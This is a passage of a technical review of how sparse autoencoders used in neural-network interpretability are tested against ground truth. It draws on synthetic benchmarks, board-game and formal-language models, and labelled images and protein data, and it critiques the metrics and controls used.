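Most synthetic tests use independent features, and each paper has tended to build its own test. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) offers a shared benchmark with more realistic structure. The standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average and frequencies that range from 40% down to 0.05%.

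To correlate the features, the generator draws one random number per feature from a correlated normal distribution. A feature is active if its number exceeds a threshold set by its frequency. The generator also arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees. A child feature, such as "dog", can be active only when its parent, such as "animal", is active, and each parent can have at most one active child. A child activates more strongly when its parent activates more strongly.

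Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with only 4,096 latents because they expect language models to have more features than their SAEs have latents. Training one takes 15 to 20 minutes on an H100 GPU. They tested five SAE designs at several values of L0, with five seeds each.

No SAE design recovered the features perfectly. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and the best firing F1, which peaked at about 0.88, despite poor explained variance. Ordinary classifiers trained with the true labels reached an F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the activations contained the information needed to detect them. Raising L0 increased recall but lowered precision.

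Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to explain what the previous ones left over, had the best reconstruction but poor MCC and F1. Packing the same features into fewer dimensions raised their explained variance but worsened their feature recovery, probably because more overlap between features gives a flexible encoder more ways to fit an activation with the wrong ones.

The benchmark also casts doubt on the claim by Korznikov and colleagues that more realistic data would only be harder than theirs. Its hierarchy and correlations make recovery harder, but its features interfere with each other much less. With 34 active features in 768 dimensions, the interference has a standard deviation of about 0.2 times a typical feature's strength, compared with nearly 0.5 in their data.

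Korznikov and colleagues also ran their own four designs on SynthSAEBench. At an L0 of 20, the average best-match cosine was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the other three. Matryoshka was the worst of the four, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found it the best of their five, which did not include plain TopK. The two groups also used different recovery measures and training settings, and it is unclear which difference explains the conflicting results. A ranking of designs from one synthetic study may not hold in another, even on the same benchmark.

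### Do the standard metrics track true quality?

Synthetic data can also be used to test the metrics. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench (five designs at seven values of L0) and added a perfect SAE, built from the 4,096 most frequent true features and their exact activations. He then built artificial versions of three SAEBench metrics and checked whether better SAEs scored higher.

One of the three is sparse probing, where the task is now to predict whether a chosen true feature is active. The other two remove latents and measure the effect on classifiers:

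- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) starts with a classifier for each of several related classes, such as professions. It removes the N latents that matter most to one classifier. The score is high if that classifier gets much worse and the others don't.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on examples where two concepts always occur together, such as being a doctor and being male. It removes the N latents most associated with the unwanted concept and measures how much of the bias disappears.

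The table gives rank correlations across SAEs, where 1 means the metric orders them exactly as the ground truth does and −1 means it orders them in reverse. With 35 SAEs, values between about −0.33 and 0.33 could easily be due to chance.

| Metric | Latents used or removed | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with firing F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
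| Sparse probing, single features | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing tracks MCC fairly well. It also passed a negative control, since its correlations with MCC were mostly weak when the task was to predict features too rare for the SAEs to be expected to represent. It tracks firing F1 less closely because the probe learns its own threshold for each latent, so a latent that is often faintly active when it shouldn't be barely lowers the probe's accuracy. Sparse probing also stops distinguishing good SAEs from better ones. With 16 latents, probes on almost every SAE were more than 99% accurate on single features, although MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

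TPP failed the same control. Its correlation with MCC was higher for features outside the SAE's expected range (0.42 with 10 latents removed) than for features inside it (−0.03), so TPP does not measure how well the SAE represents the features in question.

SCR ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones when it removed 10 latents, the usual setting, where it otherwise looks acceptable. This is probably because a perfect SAE represents the unwanted feature with a single latent, so removing 10 also removes nine that are unrelated to the bias. The correlation also varied from 0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin changed the structure of the artificial data.

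Because of these failures, and because both scores can fall as an SAE trains, Chanin recommends that researchers stop using TPP and SCR. He prefers sae-probes, a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of 5. With one latent, its scores across repeated runs on one SAE had a standard deviation of 0.001, compared with 0.009 for the original version. It still had trouble separating small variants of the same design.

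### What synthetic data cannot settle

Auto-interpretability scores have no synthetic version, because artificial features have no meaning to describe. RAVEL has no synthetic version either, because it needs a language model whose answers can change. Evidence about both metrics has to come from random controls and from systems trained on real data.

Synthetic data also can't show whether real models' features are linear and sparse, which is what researchers most want to know. Every generator described here adds up a few fixed directions, so the data are linear and sparse by design. A real network might store some concepts as circles or other curved shapes, or spread them over several layers. Shi and colleagues point out that an SAE still returns a reconstruction when the true features violate its assumptions, so a successful training run doesn't confirm those assumptions.

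Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe SynthSAEBench as a minimum test, since an SAE design that fails when its assumptions hold is very unlikely to work on a real model. They also argue that imperfect recovery shows that the bottleneck is the SAEs, not the theory that features are linear directions. The first argument is reasonable if the artificial data are no harder than real activations, but the crowding in 100 dimensions shows that they can be harder. The second goes too far, because the benchmark shows that SAEs can fail even when the theory is true, not that the theory is true of language models.

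Doing well on synthetic data is also weak evidence that a method will do well on real activations. TopK SAEs and the multi-step encoder did almost perfectly on artificial data but showed no such advantage on real ones. SynthSAEBench is more credible than a toy model because it reproduces several patterns seen in language models, such as the strong probing results of Matryoshka SAEs. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has, how strongly they are correlated or how deep their hierarchies go. A claim based on synthetic data should therefore hold across a range of values for these properties, as well as for the number of dimensions and the spread of feature frequencies.

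## Ground truth from rules: board games and formal languages

Board games and formal languages are closer to the real problem than synthetic data because the activations come from a trained network. A short program can still label every input exactly. However, nobody knows the true directions inside the network, so these tests can check when a latent is active but not whether its decoder direction is correct.

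### Two networks trained on lists of moves

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), a year before SAEBench, which has the same first author. They used two existing eight-layer, 512-dimensional networks of the same design. OthelloGPT was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves in Othello, where players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and turn over any line of the opponent's discs that they enclose. The other network was trained on 16 million human chess games in standard notation, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", and produces a legal move 99.8% of the time.

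Neither network received the positions of the pieces. But there are far too many possible games to memorise, and earlier researchers had shown that a linear probe can read the board from either network's activations.

For each game, the team trained more than 500 SAEs with 4,096 or 8,192 latents on the residual stream after the sixth layer. They then wrote each board property as a function that takes a position and returns 1 or 0. Piece locations give 64 × 12 = 768 properties in chess and 64 × 2 = 128 in Othello. For chess they added 14 strategic concepts, such as whether the player to move is in check or can capture the opponent's queen.

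### From activations to F1

A threshold turns each latent into a yes-or-no classifier. If fᵢ(x) is the activation of latent i and mᵢ is its highest activation in the data, then

φᵢ,ₜ(x) = 1 if fᵢ(x) > t · mᵢ, and 0 otherwise

where t takes the values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. The researchers compare this classifier with a board property and compute F1.

For example, suppose the property is "a knight is on f3", and the latent's highest activation anywhere is 5.0. These are eight invented positions:

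| Position | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 4.1 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Knight on f3 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |

The score depends on the threshold:

| t | Activation must exceed | Positions classed as "yes" | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | A–F | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | A–E | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
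| 0.2 | 1.0 | A–D | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | A–C | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

This latent's best F1 is 0.80. Coverage repeats the calculation for every latent and every property, keeps the best F1 for each property, and averages over the set of properties G:

coverage = (1/|G|) Σ_g maxₜ maxᵢ F1(φᵢ,ₜ ; g)

As written, the formula allows a different threshold for each property, but the text describes choosing the single threshold that gives the best overall coverage. A single threshold can't give a higher score than separate ones. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) reran the evaluation on OthelloGPT and also describe a single threshold in *From States to Dynamics*.

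The second measure, board reconstruction, tests all the latents together. On 1,000 games, the researchers list the properties that each latent predicts with a precision of at least 0.95. On another 1,000 games, they predict that a property is present whenever any latent listed for it is active. They then compare the predicted board with the real one:

reconstruction = (1/N) Σ_x maxₜ F1(predicted board, real board)

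where N is the number of positions. The latent in the example would qualify at t = 0.3, where its precision is 1, even though it misses two of the five knights. Other latents can fill in the gaps.

The two measures can therefore differ widely. A latent for "white pawn on e4 and white knight on f3" is precise about both pieces but misses every position with only one of them, so it helps reconstruction much more than coverage. High reconstruction shows that a simple rule can recover the board from the latents, but only coverage shows whether individual latents correspond to individual properties.

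### Scores for trained networks, random networks and probes

For piece locations, Karvonen and colleagues report the best result for each method:

| Method | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a random-weight network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe on the trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

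The gap between trained and random networks is far larger than any that Heap and colleagues found with auto-interpretability scores. A network must track the moves to represent where the pieces are, and a random network can't do that. The probes show that the trained networks represent nearly the whole board linearly, so the SAEs lose or scatter some of the information.

The chess scores leave out pieces on their starting squares. Most pieces haven't moved early in a game, so knowing how far along the transcript is is enough to guess much of the board. An SAE on the first layer, which has very little information about the board, had a reconstruction score of 0.01. Including starting squares raised its score to 0.52.

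The coverage scores for Othello need a correction. Cao and colleagues found that the evaluation averages over 192 properties (own disc, opponent's disc or empty for each square) but ignores the 64 for empty squares, so coverage can't exceed 128/192, or 0.667. If the original scores have the same limit, the trained network's 0.52 becomes 0.78 when rescaled to a maximum of 1.

The random network's coverage of 0.27 then looks no better than what a latent that is always active would achieve. The board fills up from 4 discs to 64, so on average a given player has a disc on a given square in about 27% of positions. A latent that is always active would have a precision of 0.27 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of about 0.42. Multiplying that by 0.667 gives 0.28. This rough calculation is not in either paper, but it shows why coverage needs a baseline. For a property that is true in a share p of positions,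 a latent that is always active has an F1 of 2p/(1 + p).

Scores for the strategic concepts in chess show how much the choice of property matters:

| Property | Probe, trained network | SAE coverage, trained | SAE coverage, random | SAE reconstruction, trained | SAE reconstruction, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| En passant capture is legal | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
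| Player has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Player can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Player has a fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

The latent for en passant is the most convincing. This capture is legal only immediately after an enemy pawn has moved two squares and landed beside one's own pawn, so detecting it requires knowing where the pawns are. The perfect score for check is less convincing, because chess notation marks a check with a plus sign, and the network only has to carry that sign forward a few characters.

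The queen latent has an excellent score, but the random control scores almost as well. Karvonen and colleagues explain that random networks can do well on properties that correlate with the move number or with patterns in the notation. Coverage for "can give check" is also nearly the same in both networks, and an always-active latent would score 0.54 if the property held in 37% of positions. For forks, even the probe reaches only 0.68, so the low SAE score may reflect what the network represents rather than a failure of the SAE.

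These are scores for the best SAEs, and others can do much worse. Cao and colleagues compared eight SAE designs on OthelloGPT, all with 8,192 latents and an L0 of roughly 180 to 260. Their reconstruction scores ranged from 0.464 to 0.938. Design may not explain the whole range, because five of the SAEs came from the original release and three were new and trained on rescaled activations. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) cites an earlier report that found only 9 of 180 board features in OthelloGPT. A single SAE's failure to find the board is therefore weak evidence about SAEs in general.

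The larger dictionaries scored higher on both board measures, although L0 and loss recovered did not distinguish them from the smaller ones. Karvonen and colleagues take this as a sign that the board measures detect real improvements. But coverage uses only the best latent for each property, so a larger dictionary also has more chances of a good match.

The published file of Othello games is sorted by opening moves. Cao and colleagues found that the usual way of shuffling it draws a sample of n games from only the first n + 10,000, so a sample of 1,000 games comes from the first 11,000. Samples drawn with two different random seeds therefore come from the same small part of the file, and agreement between them is not a replication.

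### Latents that match a grammar but don't affect the output

Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained small transformers, with two layers and 128 dimensions, on three artificial languages:

- Dyck-2 consists of correctly matched brackets of two types. A parser has to remember which brackets are still open.
- Expr consists of arithmetic expressions with the operator first. Operators take one, two or three arguments, and the arguments can themselves be expressions.
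- English is a simple fragment of English, with ten words for each of six parts of speech.

More than 99% of the sequences each network generated were valid. In Expr, a parser needs only a counter of how many expressions are still missing. The counter starts at 1, rises by n − 1 after an operator with n arguments, and falls by 1 after a digit. For example, a two-argument operator, a three-argument operator and a digit take the counter from 1 to 2, then to 4, then to 3.

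The team trained SAEs on the output of the first layer, inspected the latents by hand, and measured how strongly each latent's activation correlated with its proposed explanation. One latent in Expr was active when exactly one expression was missing (a correlation of 0.97). One latent in Dyck-2 was active when at least 11 brackets were open (0.92). In English, latents correlated with adverbs (0.999), adjectives (0.985), verbs (0.96) and conjunctions (0.93).

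The counter depends on the whole sequence so far, so it is better evidence of computation than the part-of-speech latents, even though their correlations are higher. In this version of English, each word belongs to one part of speech, so a latent for adverbs only has to recognise ten words, and the learned embeddings could be enough for that.

Finding such latents depended heavily on the training settings. To check reconstruction, the researchers replaced the activations with the SAE's output and measured how often the network still generated valid sequences. These are averages over several dictionary sizes and sparsity levels:

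| SAE type and normalisation | Dyck-2 | Expr | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, none | 49% | 99.9% | 92% |
| TopK, inputs | 50% | 99.8% | 81% |
| TopK, inputs and decoder | 3% | 69% | 50% |
| TopK, inputs and reconstructions | 0.1% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Sparsity penalty, none | 0.01% | 33% | 0.3% |
| Sparsity penalty, inputs | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

A few SAEs can be good even when the average is this low. One SAE with a sparsity penalty had a latent that correlated at 0.98 with the last token of an Expr sequence. Still, whether an SAE works at all can depend on a choice that papers often mention only in an appendix, such as what to normalise.

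Menon and colleagues then tested whether the matching latents affected the output. They fixed one latent at a value between its highest activation and the negative of that number, and let the network continue. If the network used the Expr latent as its counter, a high value should have made it stop after one more expression. In four printed examples that needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, the network generated exactly the right number whatever the value. The adjective latent should have made nouns more likely, because only a noun can follow an adjective in this grammar, but fixing it had essentially no visible effect.

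In this case, a latent with an accurate description fails a causal test. The network may still use these concepts, because other latents may carry the same information, especially in English, where the SAE allowed 128 active latents for activations with only 128 dimensions. With that much room for duplicates, changing one latent may be too small an intervention.

The researchers also tried to train SAEs whose latents do affect the output. For two similar tokens with latent lists l₁ and l₂, they added a penalty on the difference between

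g(λl₁ + (1 − λ)l₂) and λg(l₁) + (1 − λ)g(l₂)

where g is the rest of the computation, from the decoder to the output, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. Mixing the latents of two tokens should then mix the network's predictions in the same proportions. With this penalty, changing the latents for adjectives, verbs and adverbs altered the mix of words as the grammar predicts. When the mix changed a lot, however, far fewer sentences were grammatical.

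The method found no such latents for nouns, pronouns or conjunctions, and none in the other two languages. Menon and colleagues think this is because the penalty favours simple, nearly linear effects. The words that can follow an adjective, verb or adverb are always the same, but those that can follow a noun depend on whether it is the subject or the object. The penalty therefore helps find one kind of causal feature but is likely to miss others.

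### Other systems with computable states

The best recent test that combines exact labels with an effect on behaviour is also from chess. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studies Maia-2, a network that predicts the moves of human players at different skill levels. It uses 172 concepts that a program can compute from the board, mostly about which pieces are under threat. It does not use piece locations, which would be a trivial test because Maia-2 receives the board directly.

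For each concept, the researchers ranked the latents of a 16,384-latent SAE by how well their activations separated positions with and without it. They then multiplied the activations of the top latents by a constant. The test positions were ones where Maia-2 blunders when set to a low skill level but finds the best move when set to a high one. These are the results for the 71 concepts with enough positions:

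| | No change | Random latents | Matched latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best move found, lowest skill levels | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% |
| Blunders | 52.5% | 47.3% | 32.1% |
| Moves that ignore the concept | 93.7% | 83.8% | 48.6% |

The matched latents clearly affect the moves in the direction their labels imply. However, the random latents are a weak control, because most latents are inactive on any given position and multiplying an inactive latent by a constant leaves it at zero. The matched latents tend to be active because the position contains their concept. A stricter control would use random latents that are as active as the matched ones. The researchers also tuned the number of latents and the constant for each concept and skill level, so the result is about groups of latents, not single ones.

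The legality of a move is another label that can be computed exactly. Cao and colleagues replaced single moves in Othello games with illegal ones and measured the distance between the activations on consecutive turns. The distance tended to be shorter after an illegal move. Using it to detect illegal moves gave an AUC of 0.68 on the ordinary activations and about 0.75 on the latents of the best of the eight SAEs. A linear probe trained with labels reached 0.94. The detector uses all the latents at once, so its success doesn't show that any single latent represents "illegal move".

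Changing one property of an input can change others too, which makes it hard to tell which latents represent that property. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) looked for latents that represent a connection between two neighbouring cells. Adding or removing a connection can also change the correct path, and with it the latents for the path, so the researchers used decision trees to pick out the relevant latents instead of comparing mazes with and without the connection. The same problem arises in chess, where moving one piece changes many threats.

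*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) trains transformers on sequences from a process that moves between hidden states, so the state behind every token is known. It compares the states recovered from the activations with those recovered from an untrained transformer and with predictions from the last four tokens alone. The paper doesn't test SAE latents, but the comparison with recent tokens would be a useful control for them. If the last few tokens predict a label as well as a latent does, the latent's match with the label is no evidence that the network tracks longer context.

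### The network may use different terms

A latent can fail these tests because the researcher's labels don't match how the network represents the state. Othello is the standard example. In the first study of OthelloGPT, only a nonlinear probe could read the colour of each disc. Later researchers found that a linear probe works if the labels are "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, instead of "black" and "white". The same holds for the chess network.

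Even a perfect latent would score poorly against the wrong labels. Suppose a latent is active exactly when the player to move has a disc on c4, and both players are equally likely to have one there. Tested against "black disc on c4", the latent is correct when black is to move. When white is to move, it is active on white's discs and misses black's. Its precision and recall are both 0.5, so its F1 is also 0.5, and its precision is far below the 0.95 that board reconstruction requires.

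Karvonen and colleagues avoided the problem by using only the activations just before white's move, when "mine" always means white. This makes the test fair, but it also means the test can't show which of the two descriptions fits the latent. One of their chess latents was active for a knight on e2 or e7, depending on whose turn it was. They suggest that it represents an opposing knight one square in front of the opponent's back rank, so the model may represent the whole board relative to the player, not only the colours.

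The best reply to the objection is to train a linear probe on the proposed labels before testing any latents. In OthelloGPT, a probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" is right about 99.4% of the time. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) removed the probe's directions from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell to 33%, which is chance for three classes. The network therefore seems to have no second linear representation of the board in other terms, although this doesn't rule out a nonlinear one.

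A successful probe still doesn't prove that the network relies on the board. Cao and colleagues cite a study by Vafa and colleagues in which an OthelloGPT trained on championship games could accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. The evidence is better for the version trained on random games, since editing its board representation changes the predicted moves.

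### Games may be too unlike language

Heap and colleagues found little difference between SAE results on trained and random language models. They suggest that chess may differ because it lacks the sparse structure of text. If so, success on board games would be weak evidence that SAEs work on language models.

An Othello board has 34 discs on average, so about a quarter of the 128 disc properties are true at any moment, while most concepts in language are absent from most texts. These properties are also tightly linked, since a square can't hold two discs and one move can turn over many. We should therefore not expect similar scores for language, either for reconstruction, where the Othello results were good, or for coverage, where they were modest.

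The chess results suggest that the large gap between trained and random networks depends more on which concept is tested than on the game. On the same transcripts, the same SAEs showed a huge gap for en passant and almost none for having a queen. Concepts that are obvious from the text are easy to find in either network, as are single-token latents in language models. A comparable test in language would need labels that depend on context and can't be predicted from the current token or its position.

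## Ground truth from expert labels: images, biology and medicine

Outside games and artificial languages, no program can compute the labels, so people have to supply them. People have already labelled huge numbers of photographs, proteins and medical documents for other purposes. Researchers can use these labels to test SAE features on the kinds of data that networks are built to handle.

### Matching latents to attributes in images

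In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) developed a matching procedure for two widely used image networks, CLIP and DINOv2. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on each network's output for two image collections, CUB and COCO. CUB contains photographs of birds labelled for 312 attributes, such as a cone-shaped bill, and COCO contains everyday scenes labelled for 80 kinds of object.

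The procedure turns each latent into a row of ones and zeros, with a 1 for every image that activates it at all. Each attribute gets a similar row, with a 1 for every image that has the attribute. One-to-one matching then pairs each attribute with the latent that has the highest F1, much as in the board-game tests.

This works badly when the SAE has split one concept between several latents. Suppose that the first four of eight images show a bird with a striped belly. Latent A is active on striped bellies seen from the side, latent B on striped bellies seen from the front, and latent C on stripes anywhere on the bird:

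| | Images 1–8 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label: striped belly | 11110000 | | | |
| Latent A | 11000000 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Latent B | 00110000 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| A or B | 11110000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Latent C | 11111100 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

A and B each have an F1 of 0.67, but together they match the label perfectly. Klotz and colleagues find such groups with a greedy procedure that they call Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit (FBMP):

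1. List all the images that have the attribute.
2. Choose the latent that best matches this list.
3. Remove the images on which that latent is active from the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, counting the group as active whenever any latent in it is active.
5. Stop when another latent no longer raises the group's F1, or when the group reaches its maximum size (three by default).

If step 2 uses F1, the procedure chooses latent C first. C covers all four images, so nothing remains on the list and the score stays at 0.80. Klotz and colleagues therefore recommend a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision:

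F_β = (1 + β²) · precision · recall / (β² · precision + recall)

With β = 0.5, latents A and B score 0.83 and latent C scores 0.71. The procedure now chooses A and then B, and reaches 1.0.

Choosing latents one after another works better than taking the ten with the best individual scores. On COCO, taking the top ten gave a Matryoshka SAE a matching score of 0.08 with 256 latents and 0.16 with 2,048, because every extra latent added false alarms. FBMP scored 0.34 and 0.40. When Klotz and colleagues allowed groups of up to 20 latents, half of the bird attributes needed five or fewer. They suggest that an SAE hasn't properly learned an attribute that needs more than ten.

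FBMP can only join latents with "or", so it can repair only some kinds of splitting. To motivate the method, Klotz and colleagues describe an SAE that represents a striped belly with one latent for stripes and another for the belly region. Matching that pair to the label would require "and", because a bird with a striped wing and a plain belly activates the stripe latent and therefore the "or" combination. An attribute can therefore get a low score even though the SAE represents all its parts.

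### Subtracting the score of an untrained SAE

A larger dictionary is more likely to contain a good match by chance. Klotz and colleagues measured this effect with untrained SAEs, whose weights were random. For both networks and both image collections, the untrained SAE's matching score rose steadily as the dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 latents. They therefore use the same matching procedure to score both SAEs and subtract the untrained SAE's score from the trained SAE's.

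After this adjustment, the largest dictionary was often not the best. For CLIP on bird images, the adjusted score peaked at 256 latents for Matryoshka SAEs, 512 for BatchTopK and 2,048 for TopK. All the designs scored well below linear probes trained on the full activations, so the network's output contains attribute information that the SAEs don't isolate in a few latents.

This control still uses the trained network, as do the partly random SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues, so a positive adjusted score doesn't show that the attribute depends on the network's training.

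### Image pairs that differ in one attribute

A latent can match a label because it responds to something that usually appears alongside the labelled object. In one TopK SAE, the four images that most strongly activated the latent matched to "sports ball" were all tennis scenes, and one had no visible ball, so the latent may represent tennis.

To separate an attribute from its usual surroundings, Klotz and colleagues used an image-editing model to make pairs of images that differ in one respect. In 2,933 pairs of bird images, the model changed one attribute, for example from a plain breast to a spotted one, and kept the bird's pose and the background. In 2,534 pairs of COCO scenes, it removed one kind of object.

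An attribute counts as "on" if any latent matched to it is active. For each pair, δ_add is the change in this value (1 for on, 0 for off) for the added attribute, and δ_rem is the change for the removed one. The result is the targeted attribute perturbation alignment score, or TAPAScore:

TAPAScore = average δ_add − average δ_rem

If the latent for spotted breasts switches on and the latent for plain breasts switches off, the pair contributes 1 − (−1) = 2. If neither latent changes, the pair contributes 0. The COCO edits only remove objects, so the maximum score on COCO is 1, and scores from the two collections are not comparable.

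Klotz and colleagues then ran a sanity check on their own measures and three existing ones, comparing trained SAEs with an untrained SAE and with random activations:

| Measure | What it measures | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Matching score | Agreement between latents and labels | Clearly higher for trained SAEs |
| TAPAScore | Response to edited attributes | Near zero without training |
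| MonoSemanticity score | Similarity of the images that activate a latent | Little difference |
| Feature Monosemanticity Score | How closely single latents relate to labelled attributes | Little difference on CUB, clearer on COCO |
| CKNNA | Whether similar images stay similar after encoding | Higher for the untrained SAE than for trained ones |

The comparison is a little unfair to the existing measures. The two monosemanticity scores were designed for single latents, but Klotz and colleagues averaged them over whole SAEs. CKNNA measures whether the SAE preserves the structure of the data, which even a random projection can do fairly well. Still, training an SAE may barely raise these three measures, which matters for researchers who use them as evidence of interpretability.

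A higher matching score did not always come with a better response to edits. For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's bird images, the matching score rose with dictionary size up to 2,048 latents, but the TAPAScore peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. On COCO, the TAPAScore fell at the largest sizes for three of the four designs, while the matching score stayed level or improved. Across all the SAEs tested on COCO, the correlation between the two scores was near zero for FBMP and negative for one-to-one matching. On CUB it was positive. A larger dictionary probably contains more latents that track an attribute's usual surroundings.

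Klotz and colleagues conclude that moderate dictionary sizes give the most interpretable SAEs, but this may not hold for SAEs trained on far more data. On CUB, the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed unseen images worse as their dictionaries grew, which suggests that the large ones overfit the small dataset. With DINOv2, TAPAScore fell less as dictionaries grew, and for Matryoshka SAEs on bird images it was highest at the largest sizes.

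The edits also changed latents that should have stayed the same. On average, latents matched to an unedited attribute switched on or off in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for COCO scenes. Klotz and colleagues call this drift low, but 21% is high for a test of selectivity. Some of the drift may come from faulty edits, since reviewers rejected about 11% of a sample of bird pairs that had passed the automatic check.

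This test changes the image and observes the latent, unlike causal editing. A good TAPAScore therefore shows that the latent depends on the attribute, but it doesn't show that the network uses the latent.

### Protein latents and database annotations

Protein language models treat a protein as a text whose tokens are amino acids. ESM-2, one of the best known, was trained to fill in missing amino acids, without any information about what the parts of a protein do. Biologists have recorded a lot of this information in databases, which makes proteins a good test for SAEs.

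In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs with 10,240 latents on each of the six layers of a small ESM-2 model. They compared the latents with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a reviewed protein database. The concepts include binding sites, short motifs and domains, which are larger regions with a common structure or function.

Ordinary F1 penalises latents that are more specific than the labels. One latent was active on just two amino acids in each tyrosine recombinase domain, which is hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision on 45 test proteins was perfect, but its recall was 0.011, for an F1 of only 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore calculate precision for amino acids and recall for domains:

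precision = active amino acids inside a labelled region / all active amino acids

recall = labelled regions with at least one active amino acid / all labelled regions

With this change, the latent's recall and F1 are both 1.0.

Simon and Zou count a latent as matching a concept if its F1 is above 0.5. A latent that is active in every labelled region can pass with a precision just over one third, so nearly two thirds of its activity can fall outside the concept. For example, three latents matched the label for TonB-dependent receptors, a family of barrel-shaped proteins, with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. Only the first was specific to these receptors, while the other two were active on barrel-shaped proteins in general, so the label was too narrow for them. Reports should therefore give precision and recall separately, and the number of matches at a stricter threshold.

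To guard against lucky matches, Simon and Zou split 50,000 proteins into two halves and counted only latents that passed the threshold on both. They also ran the procedure on individual neurons and on SAEs trained on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights. These are the highest counts for any layer:

| | SAE latents | Neurons | SAE latents, shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units per layer | 10,240 | 320 | 10,240 |
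| Units that match a concept | 2,548 | 46 | 0 |
| Different concepts matched | 143 | 15 | 0 |

The SAE has 32 times as many units as there are neurons, which exaggerates its advantage over them. About 25% of the latents match a concept, compared with 14% of the neurons. The number of different concepts matched is more informative, although having more units raises that too. Comparing the SAE with a random dictionary of the same size would show how much of the advantage comes from size alone.

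The control with shuffled weights is the strongest evidence in the study. SAEs trained on the shuffled network had no latents that matched a Swiss-Prot concept, but hundreds that matched a particular amino acid. These are analogous to the single-token latents that Heap and colleagues found in random language models. If Simon and Zou had used only amino-acid labels, the shuffled network would also have seemed to have many interpretable latents. They trained fewer SAEs on the shuffled network (6 per layer instead of 20), but that can't plausibly explain a difference between 2,548 and 0.

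Simon and Zou also had a language model describe 1,200 latents and use the descriptions to predict how strongly other proteins would activate them. The median correlation with the actual activations was 0.72. But how well a latent's description predicted its activations was almost unrelated to how well the latent matched a Swiss-Prot concept (correlation 0.11). Simon and Zou take this as a sign that descriptions can capture patterns missing from the database. It also means that testing a description's predictions is not a substitute for comparing the latent with labels.

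Simon and Zou tested how changing latents affects the model's predictions, using one simple pattern. In collagen, a structural protein, every third amino acid is glycine. Three latents were active on glycines in such repeats. When Simon and Zou raised these latents at a single glycine, the model also became more likely to predict glycine three positions later. Raising latents for glycine in general affected predictions only at the position they changed. The repeat latents therefore influence the model in the way their activity suggests, though this is one of the easiest patterns to check.

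Laboratory data offer another way to check latents that match a label. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* first aligned latents with annotations such as "ATP binding site", then compared their activity with laboratory measurements of how mutations affect a protein. Mutations that reduced such a latent's activity at more positions also caused a greater loss of function. The SAE was not trained on these measurements, so the result is independent evidence that the latents track something relevant to the protein's function.

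### Genomes and cells

In a well-known example of a single latent with a biological label, the developers of Evo 2, a large model trained on DNA from all domains of life, reported a latent that is active on prophages, which are viral genomes inserted into bacterial DNA. They started with a concept and looked for a latent that fits it, an approach that Mukherjee, in *contrastive feature search*, calls concept-first. Auto-interpretability instead starts with a latent and looks for a description.

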